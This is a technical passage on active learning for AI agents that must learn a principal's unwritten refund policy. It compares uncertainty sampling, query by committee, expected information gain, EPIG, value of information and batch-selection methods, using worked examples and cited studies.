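Suppose the agents' interval for the score runs from 0.5 to 4.5 for one pair of refund orders and from −0.3 to 0.5 for another. The first interval is five times as wide, but it lies entirely above zero, so the agents already know which order has the stronger claim. In the second pair, either order might have the stronger claim. A method that picks the widest interval would choose the first pair, while Zhao and Jun's method would choose the second. Their criterion applies the region of disagreement to weights, since an interval straddles zero when some plausible weights favour one option and some favour the other.

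The methods they criticise come from experimental design, the branch of statistics that plans measurements. D-optimal design minimises the volume of the region of plausible weights, and G-optimal design minimises the width of the widest interval. Zhao and Jun also divide each width by the pair's distance from zero:

- G-optimal design: choose λ to minimise the largest w(z, λ)
- Zhao and Jun: choose λ to minimise the largest w(z, λ) / |s(z)|

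Here z is the vector of feature differences for a pair, s(z) is the pair's true score, and λ is the share of queries given to each pair. The width w(z, λ) is √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H measures the information the queries collect. In Zhao and Jun's version, H is the sum of λp(1−p)zzᵀ over all pairs, where p is the probability that the first option wins. Classical G-optimal design leaves out the factor p(1−p). Since widths shrink with the square root of the number of answers, a pair with half the score needs roughly four times as many answers.

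The true scores are unknown, so the algorithm approaches this ideal in rounds. After a warm-up based on G-optimal design, it estimates the scores and drops every pair whose estimate is farther from zero than a threshold. It then halves the threshold and concentrates on the remaining pairs. At the end, it repeats all the queries from these rounds and fits the final weights to the new answers, because the confidence bound holds only for queries chosen without regard to the answers used in the fit.

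Zhao and Jun prove that, with any chosen level of confidence, the final weights give the right sign for every pair. Apart from the warm-up and some technical terms, the number of answers grows with the square of the best value that their objective can reach. An easy set of pairs therefore costs less than a hard one, whereas earlier guarantees covered only the worst case. The proof assumes that:

- a weighted sum describes the preferences exactly;
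- answers follow the Bradley-Terry model and are independent of one another;
- no pair is an exact tie;
- the builder knows a lower limit on how sharply the choice probabilities respond to the scores.

Independence is doubtful with a single principal, because a manager who sees the same pair twice will probably repeat the first answer, including any mistake. The constants are also so large that, for seven pairs, three features and 95% confidence, the warm-up alone requires more than 180,000 answers. The theorem explains what makes a problem hard, but nobody could use it to decide how many questions to ask a human principal.

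Their second algorithm is more practical. It repeatedly asks about the pair with the most "remaining uncertainty", which is half the interval's width minus the distance of the estimated score from zero. For the two refund pairs, this is 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so it picks the second. Zhao and Jun analyse an example with d features, where each query tests one feature and one of the features has a very small weight ε. The number of answers needed is on the order of d/ε² when selecting by width and d + 1/ε² with their rule. With 15 features and a smallest weight of 0.1, that is 1,500 answers compared with 115, ignoring constants and logarithms.

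Zhao and Jun tested this greedy rule against five alternatives, including random selection, uncertainty sampling and D-optimal design. They used three public preference datasets, with batches of 50 queries and 50 repeated runs. The greedy rule predicted preferences most accurately on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses and on UltraFeedback. On the third dataset, Nectar, it was the most accurate early on, but uncertainty sampling later matched it. On the Anthropic data, D-optimal design started well and then stalled, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and caught up. Zhao and Jun also used the learned weights to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two separate models judged the greedy rule's picks better than those of all five alternatives, though some of the differences were within the margin of error.

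Uncertainty sampling did poorly in a synthetic test of the round-based algorithm. The test used 15 features and 100 pairs, of which 60 were easy and 40 were hard. The hard pairs had scores near zero and shared one direction. Uncertainty sampling concentrated on them and left the other directions almost unmeasured. After 10,048 answers, and again after 20,000, it had settled far fewer pairs than the other methods, and Zhao and Jun's algorithm had settled the most. The test used a practical version of the algorithm, with a warm-up of only 75 answers, but both totals are still far more answers than one principal could give.

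Their approach also uses most of its queries on the closest comparisons, which people answer least consistently. These may be the least important comparisons too, because if the principal barely prefers one option, choosing the other does little harm. The goal of getting every sign right doesn't account for this. A builder who can accept a few errors could stop asking about a pair once its whole interval is close to zero.

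### When the first model is overconfident

These methods all use the agents' current beliefs to find the gaps in those beliefs. Suppose a language model sets the starting probabilities and gives 98% to the readings that treat a long claims record as abuse. A's predictive entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.14, which puts A and B at the bottom of the list. A committee of three readings drawn from these probabilities would be unanimous on A 94% of the time. If the principal's reading is among the other 2%, the agents may use up their queries before they discover that.

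The Cohn-Atlas-Ladner algorithm would still select A, because it needs only one surviving reading to differ from the rest. It fails when the right reading is missing. If nobody thought of question 2, all the readings would give the same answer for C, and every method described so far would give C a score of zero.

To test the effect of unreliable confidence, Bui and colleagues randomly rescaled a model's confidence for each image in a set of handwritten digits. Least-confidence sampling then selected uninformative images. Their remedy uses calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If a calibrated model gives each of a group of cases an 80% chance of a refund, the principal would refund about 80% of them. The method estimates how badly calibrated the model is on each unlabelled case from labelled cases with similar predictions. It queries the worst-calibrated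 cases first and uses least confidence to break ties.

On a dataset of clothing images, this method reached 81.9% accuracy, compared with 79.6% for ordinary least confidence and 77.9% for random selection. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of photographs, the figures were 67.0%, 66.1% and 63.8%. The estimate improves with more labels, so a dozen answers from a principal would give it very little data.

*When Active Learning Fails, Uncalibrated Out of Distribution Uncertainty Quantification Might Be the Problem* (2025), however, found that calibrating the uncertainty scores had little effect or made results worse compared with random selection. In some tests, calibration lowered the priority of the uncertain cases that the model needed to learn from. Bui and colleagues used calibration error to decide what to query, while this study adjusted the scores themselves, which can't supply information that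 the model never had.

For the refund agents, the easiest protection is to start with equal probabilities and reserve a few queries for random orders. Five random orders have a 34% chance of including one where the decision depends on the promised date, even if nobody has thought to ask about that date, but almost no chance of including one from a business account.

### Cases that no answer can teach

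Uncertain cases also include some that the learner cannot learn from. Settles notes that uncertainty sampling and query by committee both tend to select outliers, which are so unlike the rest of the pool that knowing their answers does little to help with the other cases. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) documented a severe version of this problem in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about images.

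Eight selection methods, tested with five models on four datasets, generally did no better than random selection. The models never learned 25–30% of the examples in these datasets. Some were questions about text in the image, some required outside knowledge, and some were underspecified, such as "what is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several objects. The selection methods picked many of these examples early and moved to easier ones only as the hard ones ran out.

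BALD, one of the methods that failed, also measures disagreement. It runs one neural network several times with random parts switched off and treats the outputs as a committee. Its failure is a reason for caution about the good result for case E, where disagreement was zero only because all eight readings represented the principal as torn. If a language model writes readings that each give the principal a firm view on E, the readings will disagree and the agents will ask about it.

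Karamcheti and colleagues confirmed the cause by removing the hardest examples. With half the pool removed, active learning needed a third to a half as many labels as random selection. Removing a quarter or a tenth helped less. This was a diagnostic test that a builder couldn't copy directly, because the researchers identified the outliers by training on the labels of the entire pool. The models are also old, and current ones can read text in images, but underspecified questions remain a problem for any learner.

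Information density helps with isolated outliers but probably not with these, since they come in large clusters and so resemble many other cases. Karamcheti and colleagues suggest teaching the system to recognise and set aside inputs it can't learn from. *Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2023) gives a theoretical basis for abstention. The learner may decline to classify a case for a penalty slightly smaller than the expected penalty for a random guess, so it has no reason to keep requesting labels when either answer is about equally likely. Zhu proves that a learner with this option can need far fewer labels, without the usual assumption that answers contain little noise. For the refund agents, abstaining on E means recording that the principal is undecided and sending similar orders to a person.

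### Choosing between them

Uncertainty sampling needs only one prediction per case and is easy to add to an existing classifier. It suits a system that has a single probabilistic model and can collect many answers, when the principal is torn on few cases. These conditions are common when a company pays people to label thousands of images, but much less common when one manager answers a dozen questions.

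The Cohn-Atlas-Ladner algorithm suits a live stream of decisions if the list of readings is complete and the answers are reliable. Query by committee is better when there are too many readings to check them all, or when an occasional wrong answer should lower a reading's probability rather than rule it out. If the principal compares pairs of orders and the readings are weights, Zhao and Jun's greedy rule is a sensible default, with a limit on how often it may return to near-ties.

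The refund agents have eight explicit readings, so they can put all eight on the committee. They should leave G out of the pool, because asking about A covers the same question with cleaner records. A, B, C and D then have equal vote entropy, so the agents can use the number of weekly orders to rank them, asking about C first, then A, and D last.

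## Picking the next case by expected information gain

Unlike vote entropy, expected information gain (EIG) ranks the clean case A above the murky case G, because it accounts for how reliable an answer is. But it doesn't account for how many orders depend on each question. Correcting that requires scoring a case by the decisions it would improve.

### Two routes to the same number

Dennis Lindley proposed EIG in 1956 as a measure of how much an experiment is likely to teach. Here the experiment is showing the principal a case. If H stands for entropy and the vertical bar means "given", then:

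EIG = H(reading) − average of H(reading | answer)

The average remaining entropy weights each answer by its probability. In case F, the eight readings start with 3 bits of entropy. A refund has a probability of 7/8 and leaves seven readings, or 2.81 bits. A refusal has a probability of 1/8 and leaves one reading, or 0 bits. The average remaining entropy is 7/8 × 2.81 = 2.46 bits, so F has an expected information gain of 3 − 2.46 = 0.54 bits.

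Bayes' rule gives a second route. An answer multiplies a reading's probability by P(reading | answer) / P(reading), and by Bayes' rule this ratio equals P(answer | reading) / P(answer). EIG is the average logarithm of that ratio over all combinations of reading and answer. The first version of the ratio leads to the formula above, and the second leads to this one:

EIG = H(answer) − average of H(answer | reading)

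The first term is the predictive entropy that uncertainty sampling uses. The second is how uncertain the agents would still be about the answer even if they knew which reading was right.

| Case | Predictive entropy | Average entropy once the reading is known | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| E | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| F | 0.54 bits | 0 | 0.54 bits |
| G | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

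E drops out because the principal is torn under every reading, and G loses almost half its score to the 10% error rate.

The second formula is usually easier to compute because it measures uncertainty about only two possible answers. The first needs a new set of probabilities for all the readings after every possible answer to every case. This extra work makes little difference with eight readings, but it matters when the readings are free text. The same policy can be worded in many ways, so the probability a language model gives to one exact paragraph is a poor estimate of the probability it gives to the policy. Its probability for a one-word answer such as "refund" is much easier to obtain and check.

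Scores can rise as well as fall during questioning. If the principal refunds A, F's score drops to zero, because one of the three conditions for refusing F has failed. If the principal refuses A, F's score rises to 0.81 bits, because one of the four remaining readings leads to refusing F.

### How BED-LLM chooses a question

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, apply EIG to hypotheses written in free text. Their system repeats five steps:

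1. A language model lists hypotheses that fit the conversation so far. In guessing games it aims for at least 15, all written in one response with instructions to vary them, because separate requests keep producing the same few.
2. The model estimates how likely each earlier answer would be if a hypothesis were true. The system rejects the hypothesis if any of those probabilities is below 0.2. It also keeps the survivors from the previous turn, and it gives every hypothesis equal weight.
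3. The model writes about 15 candidate questions, each with a fixed set of possible answers.
4. The model estimates the probability of every answer under every hypothesis, and the system computes each question's EIG.
5. The system asks the question with the highest EIG, records the answer and starts again.

The estimate in step 4 is the second formula applied to a sample of N hypotheses:

EIG ≈ H(p̄) − (1/N) Σ H(pₙ)

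Here pₙ gives the probability of each answer if hypothesis n is true, and p̄ is the average of pₙ over the sampled hypotheses. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the score with a game about a famous person. "Is this person European?" scores 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80 bits. A question about whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal scores 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01 bits, because knowing who the person is would barely make the answer easier to guess.

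The filter in step 2 would mishandle case G. If the principal chooses a refund, the filter would discard the four readings that favour refusal, because they give that answer a probability of only 0.1, which is below the threshold. One of those readings may still be right. Writing new hypotheses on the next turn doesn't help, because the filter checks them against the same answer. The refund agents can avoid the problem by updating exact probabilities for their eight readings.

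### How well it worked

Choudhury and colleagues tested the system with six models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Large and Qwen2.5-72B. In Twenty Questions, the model had to identify 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 other things without seeing the lists, while a second model answered. On average, BED-LLM's success rate was 37.4 percentage points higher than that of a plain prompt for the next question. GPT-4o's results on celebrities show how much each part of the system contributes:

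| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 45% |
| Prompt to reason before each question | 63% |
| BED-LLM's candidate questions, with the model judging which is best | 50% |
| Predictive entropy alone | 64% |
| EIG with unfiltered hypotheses | 52% |
| EIG by the first formula | 55% |
| Full BED-LLM | 86% |

Each figure has a standard error of four or five points, so the gap between 64% and 86% is unlikely to be due to chance. Subtracting the second term produced that gap and required no extra estimates from the model, since both terms use the same ones. The filter had an even larger effect, because the model often proposed people whom earlier answers had ruled out. In one game, GPT-4o-mini suggested Angela Davis and Rosa Parks after being told that the person was male.

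Qwen2.5-72B took about two and a half hours to complete all the animal games with BED-LLM, 26 minutes with the plain prompt and 41 hours with the first formula. Choudhury and colleagues also tried showing the model the earlier conversation while it estimated the answer under each hypothesis. This lowered the success rate in 13 of 15 combinations of model and category. So when a builder asks a model what the principal would say under a given reading, the prompt should contain only that reading and the case.

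A second test was closer to learning what a principal wants. OpenAI's o3 turned 200 real viewers' film ratings into written taste profiles, and a model played each viewer. The questioner asked each simulated viewer five multiple-choice questions, then recommended ten films for it to rate. BED-LLM's recommendations scored higher than those from the plain prompt, but choosing questions by predictive entropy alone did no better than the prompt. Many questions about taste have answers that are hard to predict but reveal little about which films a viewer likes, such as the viewer's favourite ice cream. Because the viewers and their ratings of the recommendations were simulated, the test doesn't show how much a real person would gain.

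### Newer models

Filbry and colleagues repeated the animal game with three 2026 models in reasoning mode: Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Qwen-3.6-35B-A3B. BED-LLM no longer consistently beat a prompt, which did better in parts of the game. But the prompt told the model to list up to ten animals, propose up to ten questions, work out the EIG of each and ask the best one. The result therefore isn't evidence against EIG, but suggests that these models can run the procedure without outside code. The models' training data also covers animals well, but it can't include this retailer's refund policy, which is unwritten.

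*Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (2026) measured the information gained from yes-or-no questions in a geographical guessing game. Models with stronger reasoning gained more per question, especially early on. The game required models to ask questions, but in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) let GPT-5.4-mini choose between answering an ambiguous request and asking about it. When they raised its reasoning effort above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions. They suspect that it spent the extra reasoning composing a better answer.

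Another option is to train a model to ask informative questions, which avoids calculating EIG at every turn. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a model during training for the EIG of its questions in Twenty Questions. The model outperformed methods that calculate EIG during the conversation, used much less compute, and also improved on a test of clinical dialogue. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trained models to imitate a Bayesian agent that maximises EIG, but found no such transfer when it held out one task at a time. A model trained on guessing games therefore may not ask good questions about refunds. Calculating EIG directly is also trivial with seven cases and eight readings.

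### When the answer is a draft

EIG needs a list of possible answers, which doesn't exist if the principal edits a draft. Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, faced the same difficulty in a different problem, where they wanted to find the best of many language models for a job by paying for reference answers to only a few prompts. They derived an approximation to EIG that compares the candidates' outputs with each other:

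similarity score = Σⱼ Σₖ P(j) P(k) s(j, k)

P(j) is the current probability that candidate j is the best, and s(j, k) measures how similar the outputs of j and k are. The method picks the prompt with the lowest score. On all 23 datasets, it needed fewer reference answers than the best alternative, up to 81.8% fewer.

The refund agents could treat each reading as a candidate. They would draft the reply to a customer under every reading and show the principal the case where the drafts differ most across the likely readings. Like vote entropy, this measure of difference doesn't account for how reliable the principal's answer will be, so it doesn't distinguish A from G.

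### From readings to decisions

C and D each have an EIG of one bit because EIG measures progress towards the right reading and weights every open question equally. The retailer wants the right reading only as a means to correct refund decisions.

*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) shows how much these goals can differ. Suppose a learner needs to predict a smooth curve between 0 and 1 but takes all its measurements far outside that range. As it takes more measurements, spaced farther apart, the information it gains about the whole curve grows without limit, while the information it gains about the part it needs to predict shrinks to zero.

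Their alternative is expected predictive information gain (EPIG), which measures what an answer would teach about a randomly drawn target decision:

EPIG(x) = average over x\* of [H(y\*) − average of H(y\* | answer to x)]

Here x is the case shown to the principal, x\* is a decision drawn from those the agents will actually face, and y\* is the right verdict on x\*. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces the measure to David MacKay, who introduced it in 1992 as "Mean Marginal Information Gain". *When, Where, How* (2026) used it with models for tabular data. It notes that a case gives zero information about a target exactly when no possible answer to the case would change the prediction for the target.

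In the refund example, a reliable answer to C gives one bit about each of 800 decisions out of 10,000 and nothing about the rest, so C's EPIG is 0.08 bits. A scores 0.05 and D scores 0.001. Information density gave the same numbers, but someone first had to decide which orders counted as similar. EPIG is calculated from the readings instead, and two orders are related if the verdict on one helps predict the verdict on the other.

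Bickford Smith and colleagues found that BALD, which maximises EIG about a model's parameters, led to less accurate predictions when they enlarged the pool. A larger pool contains more obscure cases, and BALD tends to pick them. EPIG often led to more accurate predictions than BALD, and its advantage was greatest when much of the pool was irrelevant.

A pool of refund cases written by a language model could cause the same problem. If two readings differ only on parcels delivered by drone, and the retailer has no drones, a drone case would still rank highest on EIG but have zero EPIG. Computing EPIG doesn't require the principal's verdict on the target decisions, so the agents can use a sample of logged orders as targets and still choose their queries from the invented cases. But the sample must cover the orders that matter, because D's EPIG is zero if the sample contains no business accounts.

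### What a wrong decision costs

EPIG treats every target decision as equally important. The expected value of information also takes into account what the agents would do with an answer and what their mistakes would cost. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, trace it to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's work of 1961 and Ronald Howard's of 1966. In their notation, U(θ, a) is the benefit of action a if reading θ is right, and b(θ) is the reading's current probability. The best the agents can expect without asking is:

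V(b) = the highest value, over all actions a, of Σ b(θ) U(θ, a)

The value of a question q is the average improvement once the agents can adapt to the answer y:

VoI(q) = Σ P(y) V(b after y) − V(b)

For the refund agents, an action is a complete set of verdicts for the week, and each wrong verdict adds one unit of loss. Before anyone asks about A, the agents have an even chance of being wrong on each of 500 decisions, so they expect 250 mistakes however they decide. A reliable answer prevents all 250. By the same reasoning, asking about C prevents an average of 400 wrong decisions a week, and asking about D prevents 5.

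| Case | EIG | EPIG | Wrong decisions avoided per week | Value if business-account errors cost 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 bit | 0.050 bits | 250 | 250 |
| C | 1 bit | 0.080 bits | 400 | 400 |
| D | 1 bit | 0.001 bits | 5 | 500 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 0.54 bits | 0.018 bits | 164 | 288 |
| G | 0.53 bits | 0.027 bits | 200 | 200 |

The order changes in the last column. If a wrong decision about a business account costs 100 times as much as any other, perhaps because the customer takes a large contract elsewhere, D is worth 500 and comes first. F also overtakes A, since its answer is slightly relevant to business accounts too. D overtakes A once a wrong decision about a business account costs more than 50 times as much as any other, and it overtakes C above 80 times, so a rough estimate from the principal will often be enough to settle the order.

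The figure of 500 assumes that both kinds of mistake are expensive. If wrongly refusing a business customer costs 100 and wrongly refunding one costs 1, the agents can refund all ten orders by default, at an expected cost of 10 × ½ × 1 = 5 a week. D is then worth 5 again, because the agents can already avoid the serious error cheaply. A builder should therefore ask the principal about the cost of each kind of mistake separately.

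The order of the questions matters only if the principal might stop early or the agents keep making decisions between answers. A principal who answers A, C and D in one sitting resolves all three questions whatever order they come in.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared the two measures on ambiguous questions from users. Their system asks only when the value of the answer outweighs the burden of asking, and they built a second version that uses EIG instead. With GPT-5.4-mini, the EIG version and another that asked until entropy had fallen far enough were nearly as correct as the original, but they needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. A question can reduce uncertainty about what the user meant without changing the best reply. The users were simulated, although human annotators agreed with most of the simulator's decisions to accept or reject an answer.

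Dong and colleagues tested whether an agent adjusts to the stakes by having it guess an animal for a reward of 1 or diagnose a disease for a reward of 10, with the same penalty per question. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, value of information matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions across all their tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it did worse than the best alternative when the penalty was high. At the highest penalty it scored −0.96, while asking nothing scored zero. The alternatives were mostly rules for how long to keep asking, so these results provide less evidence about which question to choose.

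Both systems rely on a language model to estimate the benefit of each action or the probability of each reading, so a poor estimate can make a question look more or less valuable than it is. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) avoids this problem in its benchmark by turning each task into an optimisation problem, which lets a solver compute exactly how much each missing fact could change the best decision. The refund agents can approximate this calculation by counting logged orders.

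### Looking only one step ahead

All of these scores measure only what a single answer would achieve. That is enough in the main refund example, where three one-bit answers settle three bits of uncertainty and no yes-or-no answer can give more than one bit. It can fail when a question is useful mainly because of what it makes possible later. For example, the agents might ask for permission to read last year's complaints. The reply reveals nothing about the readings, so the question's EIG is zero, but the complaints could contain much clearer cases than the pool does.

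Value of information has a further problem, because several answers may be worth something together when each is worth nothing alone. Suppose the agents are 95% sure that a long record of claims doesn't count as abuse, and the only cases left on the subject are murky ones like G:

- If the principal refuses one of them, the probability falls to 68%, and the agents still refund such customers. If the principal refunds it, they become more confident and do the same. Neither answer changes a decision, so the value is zero.
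- If the principal refuses two of them and the errors are independent, the probability falls to 19%, and the agents reverse their verdict on 500 decisions a week. Asking about both would avoid about 15 wrong decisions a week on average.

An agent that looks only one step ahead would never ask the first question. EIG scores that question at 0.12 bits, so EIG is the better guide here, even though it is the cruder measure. A simple safeguard is to rank cases by value of information but check EPIG before concluding that nothing is worth asking.

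Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call their own one-step estimate "tractable but myopic". Kriz and colleagues address the problem during training by adding up the EIG of the next K questions, with later ones counting for less:

reward = EIG₁ + γ EIG₂ + γ² EIG₃ + …

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. They found that this can help in environments where a good plan begins with an uninformative question. For a small pool, a builder can search ahead by computer. Seven cases, each with two possible answers, allow 7 × 6² × 5⁴ = 157,500 different three-question plans, which a computer can check quickly. The number of plans grows fast with larger pools, and the quality of the search depends on the accuracy of the probabilities it uses. Planning a sequence also differs from choosing several cases to show at once, where the agents have to avoid duplicates such as A and B.

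### Starting from the wrong beliefs

EIG, EPIG and value of information are as vulnerable to overconfidence as uncertainty sampling, and they can't reveal a missing reading either. If the agents start out 98% sure that a long claims record counts as abuse, they expect showing A to prevent only 2% of 500, or 10, wrong decisions a week, so they rank it far below C. If the principal holds the other view, the agents are making 500 wrong decisions a week.

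Language models tend to create this kind of overconfidence. When Choudhury and colleagues asked a model 200 times for a famous person who fitted the answers to two questions, most of its replies named the same few people. BED-LLM therefore asks for a varied list and gives each hypothesis equal weight. Kriz and colleagues fix the list of hypotheses outside the model they are training, so the list can include hypotheses the model would be unlikely to suggest.

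The agents may also misjudge how the principal answers. BED-LLM kept its advantage when a different model answered the questions, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' system still worked with a simulated user who paid little attention. Neither test involved real people, who may be inconsistent in ways a simulator isn't.

A quick check is to score the pool twice, once with the language model's starting probabilities and once with equal ones. In this example, A scores 10 under the first and 250 under the second. A gap that large means A's low rank depends on the language model's starting probabilities, which nobody has tested. Showing A to the principal would test them in about a minute.

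## Picking a varied set of cases to show together

The previous section scores cases one at a time, which works well when the agents can rescore the pool after every answer. But when a principal reviews a short list once a week, the agents must choose the whole list before they see any of the answers, and they may learn the same thing from all of the best-scoring cases.

A, B, C and D tie at 1 bit each, so a top-three list could be A, B and C, which leaves the question about business accounts open. This kind of overlap is more likely in a pool of logged orders, where 1,310 orders a week carry 1 bit each. If the agents pick three of those at random, the list covers all three questions about 1% of the time, and all three orders are about the same question 28% of the time. Ranking by the number of wrong decisions avoided doesn't help, because 800 orders about the promised date would fill the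 top of the list.

If the principal works through the cases on a screen, the agents can rescore between answers and avoid the problem. A fixed list suits a principal who replies by email, or several people who share the work.

### Scoring the list as a whole

The expected information gain of a list uses the same formula as for a single case, with all the answers taken together:

EIG(list) = H(all answers) − average of H(all answers | reading)

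The answers to A and B always match, so showing both has two equally likely outcomes and gives 1 bit of information. Showing A and C has four equally likely outcomes and gives 2 bits. Showing A, C and D has eight and gives 3 bits, which is enough to determine the reading.

| List | Sum of individual scores | Joint information | Wrong decisions avoided per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 2 bits | 1 bit | 250 |
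| A, C | 2 bits | 2 bits | 650 |
| Three orders like C | 3 bits | 1 bit | 400 |
| A, B, C | 3 bits | 2 bits | 650 |
| A, C, D | 3 bits | 3 bits | 655 |

Replacing B with D adds a full bit of information but prevents only five more wrong decisions, so the agents should also compare lists by how many wrong decisions each prevents.

With seven cases, the agents can score all 35 possible lists of three. Larger pools rule this out. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, calculate that there are about 2.25 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose 10 questions from 200. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, therefore build the list greedily:

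1. Start with an empty list.
2. For every remaining case, compute the joint information of the list with that case added.
3. Add the case that gives the highest total, and repeat until the list is full.

If the procedure starts with A, then C and D would each add 1 bit, F would add 0.41 bits, and B, E and G would add nothing. The procedure picks C and then D.

The calculation gets harder as the list grows, because every extra case multiplies the number of possible answer combinations. Ten approve-or-refuse cases have 1,024 combinations, but ten images with ten possible labels each have ten billion. Kirsch and colleagues computed the score exactly for roughly the first four images in a batch, then estimated it for the rest from 10,000 random samples. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov, 2023) presents an approximation that needs less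 computation for large batches.

Kirsch and colleagues compared their method, BatchBALD, with the usual practice of taking the images with the highest individual BALD scores. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, both methods chose ten images at a time. BatchBALD typically needed 200 labels to reach 95% accuracy, and the usual practice needed 250. The researchers then put three slightly different copies of every digit in the pool. With these copies, the usual practice did worse than random selection, while BatchBALD still performed well.

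### Diminishing returns and the greedy guarantee

Cases like G show how the value of similar questions declines. If the principal's errors are independent, the first such case gives 0.53 bits about question 1, a second adds 0.21 and a third adds 0.12. A score with this pattern is called submodular. Formally, if every case on list S is also on list T, then adding a new case x must help S at least as much as it helps T:

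F(S + x) − F(S) ≥ F(T + x) − F(T)

George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that, for such scores, greedy selection of L cases reaches at least 1 − (1 − 1/L)^L of the best score possible with L cases. That is about 70% for three cases, and it stays above 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, for a list of any length. In the refund example, the guarantee is about 2.1 of the 3 bits, and the greedy list gets all 3.

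The proof also requires that an empty list scores zero, that adding a case never lowers the score, and that all cases count equally toward the list's size limit. Krause and Guestrin (2012), in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, show that information gain meets the mathematical conditions if the answers are independent once the hidden truth, here the reading, is known. A weekly list could break this assumption, since a principal who sees cases A and B on the same page may answer B to match their answer to A.

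In their counterexample, the goal is to learn whether two fair coins match, and seeing only one coin gives no information about that. Likewise, the agents might want to know only whether the principal treats two depots alike. A greedy procedure would then assign no value to a first question about either depot. EPIG can have this problem too, because it scores what answers reveal about particular decisions, and the answers may still depend on each other when those decisions are known.

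Value of information doesn't have the guarantee either. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014) proves that it isn't submodular. The previous section's pair of murky cases is an example, since they are worthless on their own but useful together.

If some cases take longer to read, the agents can divide each case's gain by its reading time. Krause and Guestrin describe a version that keeps the full guarantee by also trying every possible starting set of three cases, and a much faster one that guarantees half as much. All these guarantees are relative to the agents' own readings and probabilities, so they don't protect against leaving out the right reading.

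### Methods that spread cases out

Calculating joint information requires a probability for every answer under every reading. Many methods avoid this by measuring how similar the cases are and choosing a varied set.

In *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Sener and Savarese (2017) choose cases so that every case in the pool is close to a selected one. This is the k-center problem, and the chosen cases form a "core-set". The greedy method repeatedly adds the case whose nearest selected case is farthest away. Their theorem bounds the difference between a model's average error on the labelled cases and its average error on the whole pool. Apart from a term that shrinks as the pool grows, the bound is proportional to the covering radius, the largest distance from any case to its nearest labelled one. An extra label therefore improves the guarantee only if it reduces that radius.

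The method doesn't use the readings, so on raw order data it would pick unusual orders, such as the one with the most expensive parcel or the longest delay. It would also waste the principal's time on the many orders where all the readings agree. The agents can instead describe each order by its verdicts under the eight readings and measure the distance between two orders as the number of verdicts that differ. The distance is then zero between A and B and four between A and C. All the orders on which the readings agree fall on two points, one for refunds and one for refusals.

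The agents can use a clustering algorithm to sort the pool into as many groups as the list has places, then show one case from each group. Biyik and colleagues choose the medoid, the case with the smallest average distance to the rest of its group. Averaging the group's features instead might produce an impossible case, such as an order from a customer with 7.3 earlier claims.

*Uncertainty-weighted spread.* Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*, combine uncertainty and variety in a method called BADGE:

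1. The current model guesses the answer to each case.
2. For each case, the method computes the gradient, a vector showing how the model's last layer would change if it trained on that guess.
3. It selects cases one by one, with probabilities proportional to the squared distance from the nearest gradient already selected.

For a simple yes-or-no model, the gradient's length is proportional to the probability that the guess is wrong. An order with a 50% chance of a refund has a gradient 25 times as long as a similar order with a 98% chance. Cases the model is confident about therefore cluster near zero, where the method rarely picks more than one, while uncertain cases spread out in different directions. In 231 experiments on image and tabular data, BADGE generally matched or beat the best alternative. But it started with 100 random labels, more than a principal is likely to provide. Like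 uncertainty sampling, it would also tend to pick E.

*Determinantal point processes.* A determinantal point process (DPP) is a probability distribution over sets that favours sets of dissimilar items. In the version that Biyik and colleagues use, the probability of choosing the pair i and j is proportional to

qᵢ² qⱼ² (1 − sᵢⱼ²)

Here q is a case's individual information score and s is the similarity of the two cases, from 0 to 1. If the similarity is 0.9 for A and B and 0.2 for A and C, the values are 0.19 and 0.96, so A and C are about five times as likely as A and B. For longer lists, the formula becomes the determinant of a matrix of scores and similarities. Finding the most probable set is computationally hard, so in practice the method repeatedly adds whichever case increases the determinant most.

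Biyik and colleagues tested these ideas on five simulated robot tasks. A simulated user who never made mistakes compared pairs of robot movements, ten pairs per batch, and the system learned the weights behind the user's choices. The DPP method was best on four tasks. Choosing the pairs with the highest individual scores ranked last overall, behind plain clustering. In a study with real people, ten participants answered 150 questions in each of two tasks. The system learned sensible driving after about 70 answers, but that study tested only one selection method.

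"Successive elimination", the runner-up, was best on the fifth task and is probably the easiest method to build. It finds the two most similar cases on a shortlist, removes the one with the lower score, and repeats until the list is short enough. For the refund agents, it would remove either A or B, then remove G because G scores lower than the one it kept. The shortlist must contain only informative cases, since E could otherwise survive just by being unusual.

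### Why very small budgets favour typical cases

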